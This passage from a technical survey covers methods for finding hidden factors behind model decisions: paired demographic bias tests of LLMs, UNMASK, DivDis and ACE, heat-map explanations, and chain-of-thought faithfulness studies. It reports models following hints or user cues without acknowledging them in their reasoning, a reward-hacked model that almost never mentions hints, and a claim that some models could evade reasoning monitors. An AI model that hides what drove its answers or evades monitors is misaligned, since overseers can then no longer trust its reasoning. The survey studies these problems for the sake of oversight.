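| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points |
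| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Proficient English | 4.8 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Formal tone | 3.3 points |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Better Spanish | 4.0 points |
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female candidate | 5.1 points |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | 6.0 points |

In one pair from the religion test, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, citing its debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Each response, read alone, gave a plausible financial argument. The model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

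Every gender effect the pipeline reported favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. Earlier researchers had found gender and race effects on the same CVs by hand, which supports the method. The preference for Spanish was a new finding, and the job description did not mention languages. The researchers also tested the pipeline separately by putting secret biases into Gemma 3 27B's instructions, and it detected 85 per cent of them.

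The individual figures are less certain. Only 67 per cent of the reported effects have a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes zero. In five repeated runs on loans, the pipeline found an effect of gender in all five but an effect of English proficiency in only four.

A model with few reported biases isn't necessarily less biased. The pipeline found none for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, mainly because Grok's outputs mention demographic factors so often that the filter removed 87 per cent of the candidate factors. Some of these mentions dismiss the factor as irrelevant, but the filter still counts them. To find everything that influences Grok's decisions, including factors its outputs mention, an overseer would have to run the test without the filter.

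### Candidate patterns as rules a program can run

The factors in that pipeline are descriptions such as "formal tone", which a language model has to interpret. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead requires each candidate to be a rule that a program can run, such as "the hypothesis contains the word 'never'". The researchers can then count how often the pattern occurs with each label in the training data, and test separately whether a model uses it.

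In MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the odds of the label being "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high in examples with the word "never" as in examples without it. If a third of the examples without it are contradictions, about 59 per cent of those with it are. A model could therefore improve its accuracy by using the word as a cue, but this statistic doesn't show that any particular model does.

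UNMASK looks for such patterns and tests them in several steps:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes rules. Automated checks repair rules that do not match their descriptions and merge duplicates.
2. A rule survives only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. This guards against coincidences among the many candidates.
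3. The pipeline examines cases where the pattern is present but the suspected label is wrong. A model that relies on "never" should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these than on examples without the word.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. Running the rule again confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the right answer has not changed. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.

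For $n$ successful edits, the pipeline calculates the average change in the model's probability for the suspected label $y$:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j)\Big).$$

It concludes that the model relies on the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

Ten patterns remained after the statistical steps on MNLI. They included word overlap between the two sentences, which McCoy's HANS dataset also targets, and negation in the hypothesis. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, relied on six. The results were the same in all three training runs. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though its odds ratio of 10 would have put it near the top of a list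 of likely shortcuts made by counting patterns in the data.

The pipeline tested 13 patterns that predicted whether a film review was positive or negative, and found that BERT relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a review expresses its verdict through sentiment words, so relying on them is not a shortcut. The edits may also have contributed, because they have to preserve the verdict and so probably often replace one sentiment word with another. If so, the result shows that BERT does not depend on a particular word, but it may still judge reviews by their sentiment words in general.

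People who checked 100 of the accepted edits found that 94 had kept the right answer. A more serious problem is that when several patterns occur in one example, the edit usually removes them all, and the pipeline credits each with the whole change. If removing "never" along with a high word overlap lowers the probability by 15 points, the pipeline records 15 points for each, even if one of them had no effect. The measured effects are therefore upper limits. On a dataset of online comments, BERT appeared to rely on all ten patterns when the edits removed them together, but it did not appear to rely on one of them when the edits removed that pattern alone.

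The rules can also help to correct a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several correction methods and notes that all but one need labels showing which examples contain the unwanted factor. A rule produces these labels automatically. Ravuru and Srivastava used their rules to assemble balanced groups of online comments, then retrained the last layer of BERT on these groups to recognise toxic comments. Accuracy on the group where the model did worst rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, about the same as the 70.1 per cent earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. The rules recovered six of the eight demographic identities in the hand-made labels, but missed "male" and "female".

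### Training models to disagree

Both pipelines depend on a language model to propose the right factor. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by training several models that fit the same data but give different outputs on other inputs, so that a person can choose among them.

Asking one model several times does not reliably produce such alternatives. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with missing details and sampled ten programs for each task. In one collection, all ten programs behaved the same way for 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the tasks, so a user could not have told from the samples that those tasks were ambiguous.

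Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis, which trains for disagreement directly. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. DivDis trains one network with two output layers, or *heads*. It also uses unlabelled photographs, which include cows on sand and camels on grass. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i} L(f_i) + \lambda_1\, I(f_1, f_2) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i} R(f_i).$$

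Here $L(f_i)$ is head $i$'s error on the labelled photographs. $I(f_1, f_2)$ is the *mutual information* between the heads' outputs on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much can be inferred about one head's output from the other's. $R(f_i)$ penalises a head whose overall mix of outputs is far from the expected mix, such as one that outputs "cow" for every photograph. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms.

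Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they rely on different features, because one head could reverse the other's answer on every unlabelled photograph while still relying on the same feature.

| Unlabelled photograph | Animal head | Background head | Reversed background head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow | Camel |
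| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel | Cow |

If the four combinations are equally common, the background head's answer determines the reversed head's answer, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for two identical heads. The animal head and the background head agree on half of the photographs, and their mutual information is zero because neither answer helps predict the other. DivDis therefore favours the animal and background heads.

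### How many labels the choice takes

To choose a head, DivDis selects the unlabelled inputs on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels some of them. With two heads and two possible answers, exactly one head is right on each input where they disagree. If one head follows the animal perfectly and the other follows the background, labelling a single image of a cow on sand is enough to identify the head that follows the animal.

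In practice, even the better head is sometimes wrong on inputs where the heads disagree. If it is right on 90 per cent of these inputs, one label identifies it with probability 0.9, and the majority of three labels with probability 0.97. If it is right on only 70 per cent, reaching a probability of 0.95 takes 15 labels. Labelling inputs at random takes longer, because inputs on which the heads agree do not help. If the heads disagree on one input in ten, getting three useful inputs takes about 30 random labels.

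Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels to choose a head. They tested DivDis on photographs of land birds and water birds, with training data in which the background always matched the type of bird. On each method's worst combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and an ordinary pair of networks was right 34.8 per cent of the time. A person can sometimes choose a head without new labels by looking at heat maps. In a test where each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, the heat maps showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle.

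When there are more than two candidate features, it helps to choose each example to label based on the labels already collected. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a greedy strategy that always picks the example whose label would eliminate the most remaining shortcuts. If each label eliminates half of the remaining candidates, three labels are enough to narrow eight candidates to one, but examples that divide the candidates this evenly may not exist.

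The choice of examples matters just as much when a judge sometimes overvalues wrong answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) used questions that a model already answered correctly 97 per cent of the time. Random samples of its answers therefore rarely included one that the judge had misjudged, and after 256 labels the error was still above 33 per cent. When the researchers sampled so that half of the answers were wrong, 256 labels reduced the error to 2.1 per cent.

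### Unlabelled data that keep the features apart

DivDis works only if the two features conflict often enough, but not too often, in the unlabelled data. It trains the heads to make independent predictions, so with two equally common answers it favours heads that disagree on half of the inputs. If animal and background conflict on only a tenth of the photographs, the heads also have to disagree on photographs where the two features match, and at least one head must then follow something other than the animal or the background. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents a related method, D-BAT, which maximises disagreement and so suits data where the two features always conflict.

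Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the features disagreed in the unlabelled data. Each method worked best at a particular rate of disagreement, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. If the features always agreed in the unlabelled data as well as in the labelled data, no method of this kind could separate them. Training more than two alternative models didn't meaningfully improve the results.

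Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, relaxed this requirement. A user of their method, ACE, specifies only a minimum share of unlabelled inputs on which the features conflict. ACE finds the inputs on which the heads already lean most strongly in opposite directions and trains them to disagree confidently on those, leaving the rest alone. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the heads give to "cow". If ACE has selected a photograph because the first head leans towards "cow" and the second towards "camel", the loss on it is

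$$-\ln p_1 - \ln(1 - p_2).$$

This is 0.87 when $p_1 = 0.7$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, but only 0.10 when $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, so training turns a slight difference into a clear one.

On a set of bird photographs whose training data included some exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, one ACE head identified the bird with 92.8 per cent accuracy and the other identified the background with 90.7 per cent. ACE separated the two features more cleanly than DivDis, which scored 91.0 and 72.9 per cent. But these ACE results used a minimum share of 0.5. At 0.1, ACE's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 70.9 to 53.9 per cent. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the share from the data but call it somewhat ad hoc.

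Suitable unlabelled data may not exist. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generate it with a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. If they stopped the model's training at the right time, it produced combinations that its training data lacked, such as a heart in a new colour. They then trained groups of 100 networks to disagree on the generated images. The training images showed simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label. All the networks relied on colour without the method, and 89 to 96 per cent still did with it, depending on how the researchers measured disagreement. The paper's claim that the method is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts is therefore too strong. A person choosing among the networks needs only one good alternative,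 but at most 2 per cent of them relied on shape.

For simple models, researchers can do without such encouragement. *REALITrees* (2026) lists all the decision trees that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and uses their disagreements to decide which inputs to label next. Neural networks have too many possible settings to list, so *DIVERSE* adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and searches for settings of those layers that change its predictions but not its accuracy.

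### Conflicts the training process can find for itself

Some training sets already contain exceptions to the shortcut, and researchers can find them without knowing what the shortcut is. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies the same fixed disturbance to every training input after training has finished. Examples that fit the shortcut tend to keep their predicted label because the network has learned a general rule that covers them. Predictions for the exceptions change far more often, since the network has fitted those one by one. Retraining with more weight on the exceptions raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird photographs from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when the true groups were known. The method can't help if the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut.

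For agents, developers can generate environments that separate the candidate goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that favour environments in which the agent's regret is high. For an agent that runs to the right instead of seeking the coin, these would be levels with the coin somewhere else. In grid worlds, agents trained this way were less likely to learn the wrong goal than agents trained on randomly chosen environments, though the methods did not always find the ideal policy. Developers don't have to identify the wrong goal, but the generator must be able to move the coin, and the reward must be correct wherever the coin is.

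### What the overseer still has to supply

All of these methods need some way to find candidate features. Arcuschin's pipeline can test only factors that the language model proposes or that people add. UNMASK misses topics, styles and anything else that a short rule can't express. Training for disagreement doesn't require anyone to name the factor, but the heads may come to differ on an irrelevant feature and leave the important one undiscovered.

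The test also requires a way to vary the factor. A tester can change a name on a loan application, but not the unknown property of an X-ray from which a network predicts race. Images from a diffusion model or a large unlabelled collection might happen to include the necessary variation, but the overseer would have no direct way to check.

Finally, the overseer must know which answer is right when the features conflict. Without this knowledge, a paired test can measure a feature's influence but can't show whether that influence is a fault. For some jobs, for example, it would be sensible to consider Spanish. Collecting more judgements of the same kind does not help. In robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that extra comparisons mostly reinforced standard methods' reliance on spurious features. A method that also used people's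 stated reasons kept improving, but people can give only the reasons they are aware of.

In the diamond vault, a person who labelled the disputed cases would choose the wrong head, because the video shows the diamond in place. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a benchmark modelled on this problem, and it came within one percentage point of the best method at telling real safety from faked safety. ACE didn't need labels for the disputed cases. In the benchmark, nobody tampers with the measurements when the diamond is safe, so whenever the heads disagree, the one that predicts a theft must be right. An overseer of a real system would need some other reason to believe that this head is right.

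## Explanations shown to people, including the model's own reasons

The tests in the previous section require a list of candidate features or data on which the candidates conflict. An explanation might make these unnecessary. If a picture or a sentence shows what a model's answer depended on, an overseer could notice a factor that nobody had proposed.

### Three kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* scores each part of an input by its influence on the output and displays the scores as a heat map. The simplest version takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. SmoothGrad averages these derivatives over many noisy copies of the image. A heat map shows which parts of the input influence the output, but not which of their properties matter. The heat maps for a network that relies on location and one that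 relies on shape might both highlight a star at the top right.

A *concept test* measures how strongly a model's score for a class depends on a property the user chooses, such as a hospital tag in an image. In TCAV, one such test, the user collects images with the tag and images without it. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal numbers, which gives a direction in those numbers that corresponds to the tag. The test then measures how much the class score rises when the numbers move in that direction.

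A *training-example ranking* lists the training images that most affected the network's answer on a given test image. Influence functions are one way to calculate this ranking. They estimate how much the error on the test image would change if developers gave a training image more weight and retrained. The user then looks for what the top-ranked images have in common.

### Networks with planted shortcuts

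In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all three kinds of explanation. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. In some training sets, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

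To check that the networks had learned the shortcut, they then added the mark to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the marked class. A network that switched more than 85 per cent of the time counted as a shortcut network. A normal network had to switch less than 10 per cent of the time for every mark and every class.

Three measures compare the resulting explanations. The table gives the results for hand X-rays as ranges over four attribution methods. The scale is visual similarity, where 1 means identical.

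| Measure | Heat maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut network on a marked image, and an ideal map that highlights only the mark | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut and normal networks on an unmarked image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Shortcut and normal networks on a marked image | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A good method should score high on the first measure and low on the other two. The maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one, but they mostly failed to highlight the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for normal networks, which did not rely on it, so a user could easily have concluded that those networks did.

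The second measure represents an overseer who doesn't know about the mark and looks only at unmarked images. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two networks were only weakly similar, so the shortcut seemed to leave some trace. But an overseer normally has only one network's maps, with no second set to compare them to, and nothing in an unmarked image shows that a mark is missing.

The other methods had the same weakness. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the shortcut networks looked like normal ones. The training-example rankings contained more marked images for shortcut networks, but a user would have had to choose a marked test image to notice this. A standard quality score for such rankings, the share of top-ranked images that belong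 to the right class, improved when the network relied on the shortcut.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess the dog-breed networks. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned all the participants to two groups and told only one group about the possible shortcuts. They then asked participants to rate how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

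| What participants saw | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about the shortcuts did not clearly reject the shortcut networks, whichever method they used. Among those who had been told, only those using TCAV clearly rejected the networks. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not know what to look for.

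That claim is slightly stronger than the medians support. Uninformed participants who saw heat maps or TCAV scores gave shortcut networks a median rating of 3 and normal networks a 4, so these explanations may have made them more cautious. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a one-point difference is weak evidence in these data. Informed participants who saw only predictions rated the shortcut networks a point higher than the normal ones, which is unlikely to reflect insight.

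### Information that only a trained classifier could use

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations contain more information than this study suggested. They first criticised its measures. In a toy example, the cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for ideal heat maps and 0.996 for maps of pure noise. A measure that scores both almost the same is not much use, but this criticism doesn't affect the study with people.

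They then replaced the person with a classifier. For each of three marks (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 normal ones on images of simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from, then tested it on the other 60 networks, where guessing would be right half the time. On one dataset, the classifier was right about 99 to 100 per cent of the time from heat maps, and 57 to 72 per cent of the time from concept-based explanations. It succeeded even with heat maps of unmarked images from unrelated classes, in which people could see no sign of a shortcut.

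Adebayo's team asked a different question. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as relying or not relying on a particular mark. An overseer who could produce those labels would already know the shortcut. The result does show that heat maps contain traces of shortcuts, and a tool that could find them without labelled examples would be valuable. A good test would be to develop the tool on squares and stripes, then try it on a different kind of mark.

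### Displaying the factor itself

Another approach is to show people the factor, not its location. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, use a network that compresses each image into 10 or 32 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Training encourages the numbers to vary independently, so that each may come to represent one property, such as brightness or orientation. The method then works in three steps:

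1. For each number, it measures how far apart the values for different classes lie, and how much weight a simple classifier gives to that number when predicting the class.
2. It selects the few numbers that are most closely tied to the class.
3. It varies one of these from its lowest to its highest value, keeps the rest fixed and shows a person the reconstructed images.

On a set of chest X-rays for diagnosing COVID-19, the number whose values differed most between classes represented the position of the chest. Patients with COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner, and the other patients appeared further away, with black strips above and below them. The method also found a seemingly unreported shortcut in a set of lemon photographs, where close-ups tended to show bad lemons and distant shots tended to show good ones. A heat map would have trouble showing either factor, because distance and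 zoom affect the whole picture.

In all six datasets the shortcut was among the three numbers most closely associated with the class, so the person had little to review. But most of these shortcuts were already known. A factor that always accompanies the intended feature is also hard to separate from it, and in the X-rays the lungs looked different as the chest moved. The compression might also remove faint camera traces.

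The method finds correlations in a dataset, which a given model may or may not rely on. The mugshot morphs were more specific because they followed the output of one predictor. In both cases a person has to recognise what is changing, and with the X-rays they also have to know that distance from the scanner is not a symptom.

### Putting the factor into words

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) describes a pipeline that automates part of the work of recognising shortcuts. It divides a recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, masks different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes. It then keeps the most influential tenth of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings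 from each class and lists sounds that recur in that class but not in others. The pipeline keeps a sound if at least three of the six models support it.

The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with another sound. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse when the other sound was missing.

| Target and accompanying sound | Shortcut learned? | Sounds the pipeline listed |
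|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | Yes | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | Yes | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | Yes | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | Yes | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | No | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The pipeline described three of the four learned shortcuts clearly. It described wind only as "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the recordings to identify it. The dog classifier is a useful control, because its training recordings contained clocks but the pipeline did not list them. A comparison with classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds is less informative, because their recordings contained no laughter or speech to report.

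Some descriptions were wrong. The pipeline listed "explosion" for one applause classifier, and the "sneezing" was probably a small dog's high-pitched bark. Someone has to separate such errors from real shortcuts and decide which of the correctly described sounds a classifier can legitimately use. Laughter, for example, might seem reasonable to hear with applause. The researchers knew which sounds they had planted when they scored the lists, so the experiment doesn't show how often an uninformed person would have objected to those sounds.

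### Reasons that the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An overseer can read it without special tools and could in principle find a factor in it that nobody had suspected.

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning reports what influenced its answer by using a counterfactual pair. They ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added biases such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, or an answer attributed to an authority, and that the models followed these biases without mentioning them in their reasoning.

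In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. A model that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

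Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this difference. The rate also varied with the type of hint and the method used to count acknowledgements. The table compares results from a language model, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, with results from a keyword search that passed unclear cases to three other models.

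| Hint | Acknowledged, by language model | Acknowledged, by keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A keyword search counts any mention of a professor, even if the reasoning then gives other grounds for the answer. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate here was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Chen's figure, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. Acknowledgment rates from different studies are therefore not comparable. In a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn of them.

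### Cues that arrive by other routes

In ordinary use, a model may pick up a cue from an email or document it retrieves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, information about a user's preferences. For example, a model asked about a vote on resettling refugees might also receive signs of the user's politics. The information was in either the user's message or a tool result, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

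Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, this happened less often when the cue came from a tool result rather than a user message, and also when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The researchers also measured the share of all answers given with a cue that followed the preference without the reasoning recording that decision. This share was higher for cues from tools in every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

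These figures may overstate how often a cue influences an answer without being mentioned in the model's reasoning. An answer can match a user's preference by coincidence, and the researchers did not require the cue to have caused the match, though they excluded cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue. If cues from tools influence answers less, more of the matches will be coincidences, in which there is no influence for the reasoning to mention.

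### Why an omission need not be concealment

A model may leave a hint out of its stated reasoning without hiding it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for such reasoning. Reasoning is *sound* if what it states is true of the computation behind the answer, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that mattered. Reasoning can be incomplete without containing anything false, as when a model takes a wrong sum from the prompt and doesn't mention where it came from.

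Some omissions seem to result from chance and brevity. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, sampled each model's reasoning 128 times per question. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 0.9 for one small model, but below 0.5 for two others. However, an overseer usually reads one sample, and a model that mentions a hint in only 13 per cent of samples has a 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Taking more samples did little to raise the chance that these small models would mention a hint in metadata or in a visual pattern.

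A hint can also work through reasoning that doesn't mention it. Let $x$ be the original question, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, and $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote when the question included a hint. Zaman and Srivastava give the model the original question with each piece of reasoning and compare the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{average of } \big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big].$$

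If the hinted answer has a probability of 10 per cent with the original reasoning and 35 per cent with the other, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points. With the professor hint, the effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint therefore changed the answer partly through the reasoning.

For an overseer, though, an innocent omission can be as unhelpful as a deliberate one. If the professor's opinion steered the model towards an answer, the model's reasoning may look just as it would if it had reached that answer on the merits. In the loan test of the blind-spot pipeline, the financial arguments were plausible whichever way religion had tipped the decision. Readers also cannot easily tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that language models did poorly when asked to pick out the influential steps.

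Deliberate concealment is a separate risk, and the tests for it are different. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when the researchers had instructed them to.

### Whether the reasons help to predict behaviour

Hint tests have another problem, which is that better models are less likely to fall for the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measure whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the measure is

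$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. An improvement from 80 to 84 per cent scores 0.2. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger, so the models seem to have some knowledge of their own criteria.

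Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers, all of them language models, to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Most questions in this study were short profiles that listed a few facts, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. An explanation only had to indicate which facts mattered, and an overseer could have tested each one directly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closer to the problem of an unsuspected factor, because it examines explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. There, the explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five observer models predict what the Qwen models would do. After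 training to explain themselves better, the Qwen models gave confident and specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate.

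## Telling features apart from inside the network

Heat maps and written reasons can both leave out the factor that decided an answer. An investigator with access to the network can also study the numbers it computes between input and output. These numbers may differ even between two networks that always give the same outputs.

### Two classifiers with the same answers

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks posed this as the problem of *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*. An investigator receives two classifiers and a description of a task in words, such as "decide whether a statement is true". One classifier does roughly this task, and the other does a different, possibly closely related task. Both give the same outputs on $D_a$, an ambiguous subset of the full range of inputs $D$, and the investigator can draw examples from $D_a$.

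The investigator must find out which classifier is more accurate on $D$. They may examine everything either network computes and use unrelated text, such as the underlying language model's training text. But they never get labelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree, because a few of those would be enough to answer the question.

The problem has two versions. In the *relaxed* version, the investigator also has unlabelled inputs from outside $D_a$, so they can find cases where the classifiers disagree but can't tell which one is right. DivDis and ACE work in this setting. In the *hard* version, the investigator has no inputs for the task from outside $D_a$.

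Such restrictions can arise in practice. If every X-ray with pneumonia came from one hospital and every X-ray without it from another, collecting images that break the pattern might require moving sick patients between hospitals. In the diamond vault example, people could collect the disputed cases but would label them wrongly.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its *activations*. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list has 512 entries. A single entry, or *neuron*, usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of all the entries.

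A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Most probes are linear. They compute

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

from the activations $x$, and a high score means "yes". Researchers find the weights $w$ by training on labelled examples. The replacement last layer that Glocker and colleagues used to decode race from X-ray networks was a probe. Besides not showing reliance, a probe can inherit the ambiguity of its labels. If all the nurses in its training data are women, a probe for "nurse" may turn out to be a probe for "woman".

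A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how active that direction is on this token, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on total activity,

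$$\lVert \epsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any one token. The activations for "she" might come out as three units of a direction for feminine pronouns plus one unit of a direction for the start of a sentence. Researchers call these directions features. To avoid confusion with features of the input, they are *internal features* here.

The method works only to the extent that people can recognise what an internal feature responds to. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many internal features as activations, or 32,768 at each point in the network. Crowdworkers found these features much easier to interpret than neurons. However, the autoencoders failed to reconstruct 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the method cannot reveal anything the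 model represents only in that error.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The same team used these dictionaries on a case of the hard version. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They kept a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, only for scoring.

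On the balanced set, the classifier was 87.4 per cent accurate for gender and 61.9 per cent accurate for profession. These two figures also show how it would have done on an ordinary held-out test. Let $p$ be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $q$ its accuracy for profession on the other two groups, where a correct profession is a wrong gender. Then

$$\text{profession} = \frac{p + q}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{p + (1 - q)}{2},$$

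and the two add up to $p + 0.5$. So $p$ is about 99 per cent and $q$ about 24 per cent. A held-out test from the training distribution would have contained only the first two groups, and the classifier would have looked nearly perfect.

The team's method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

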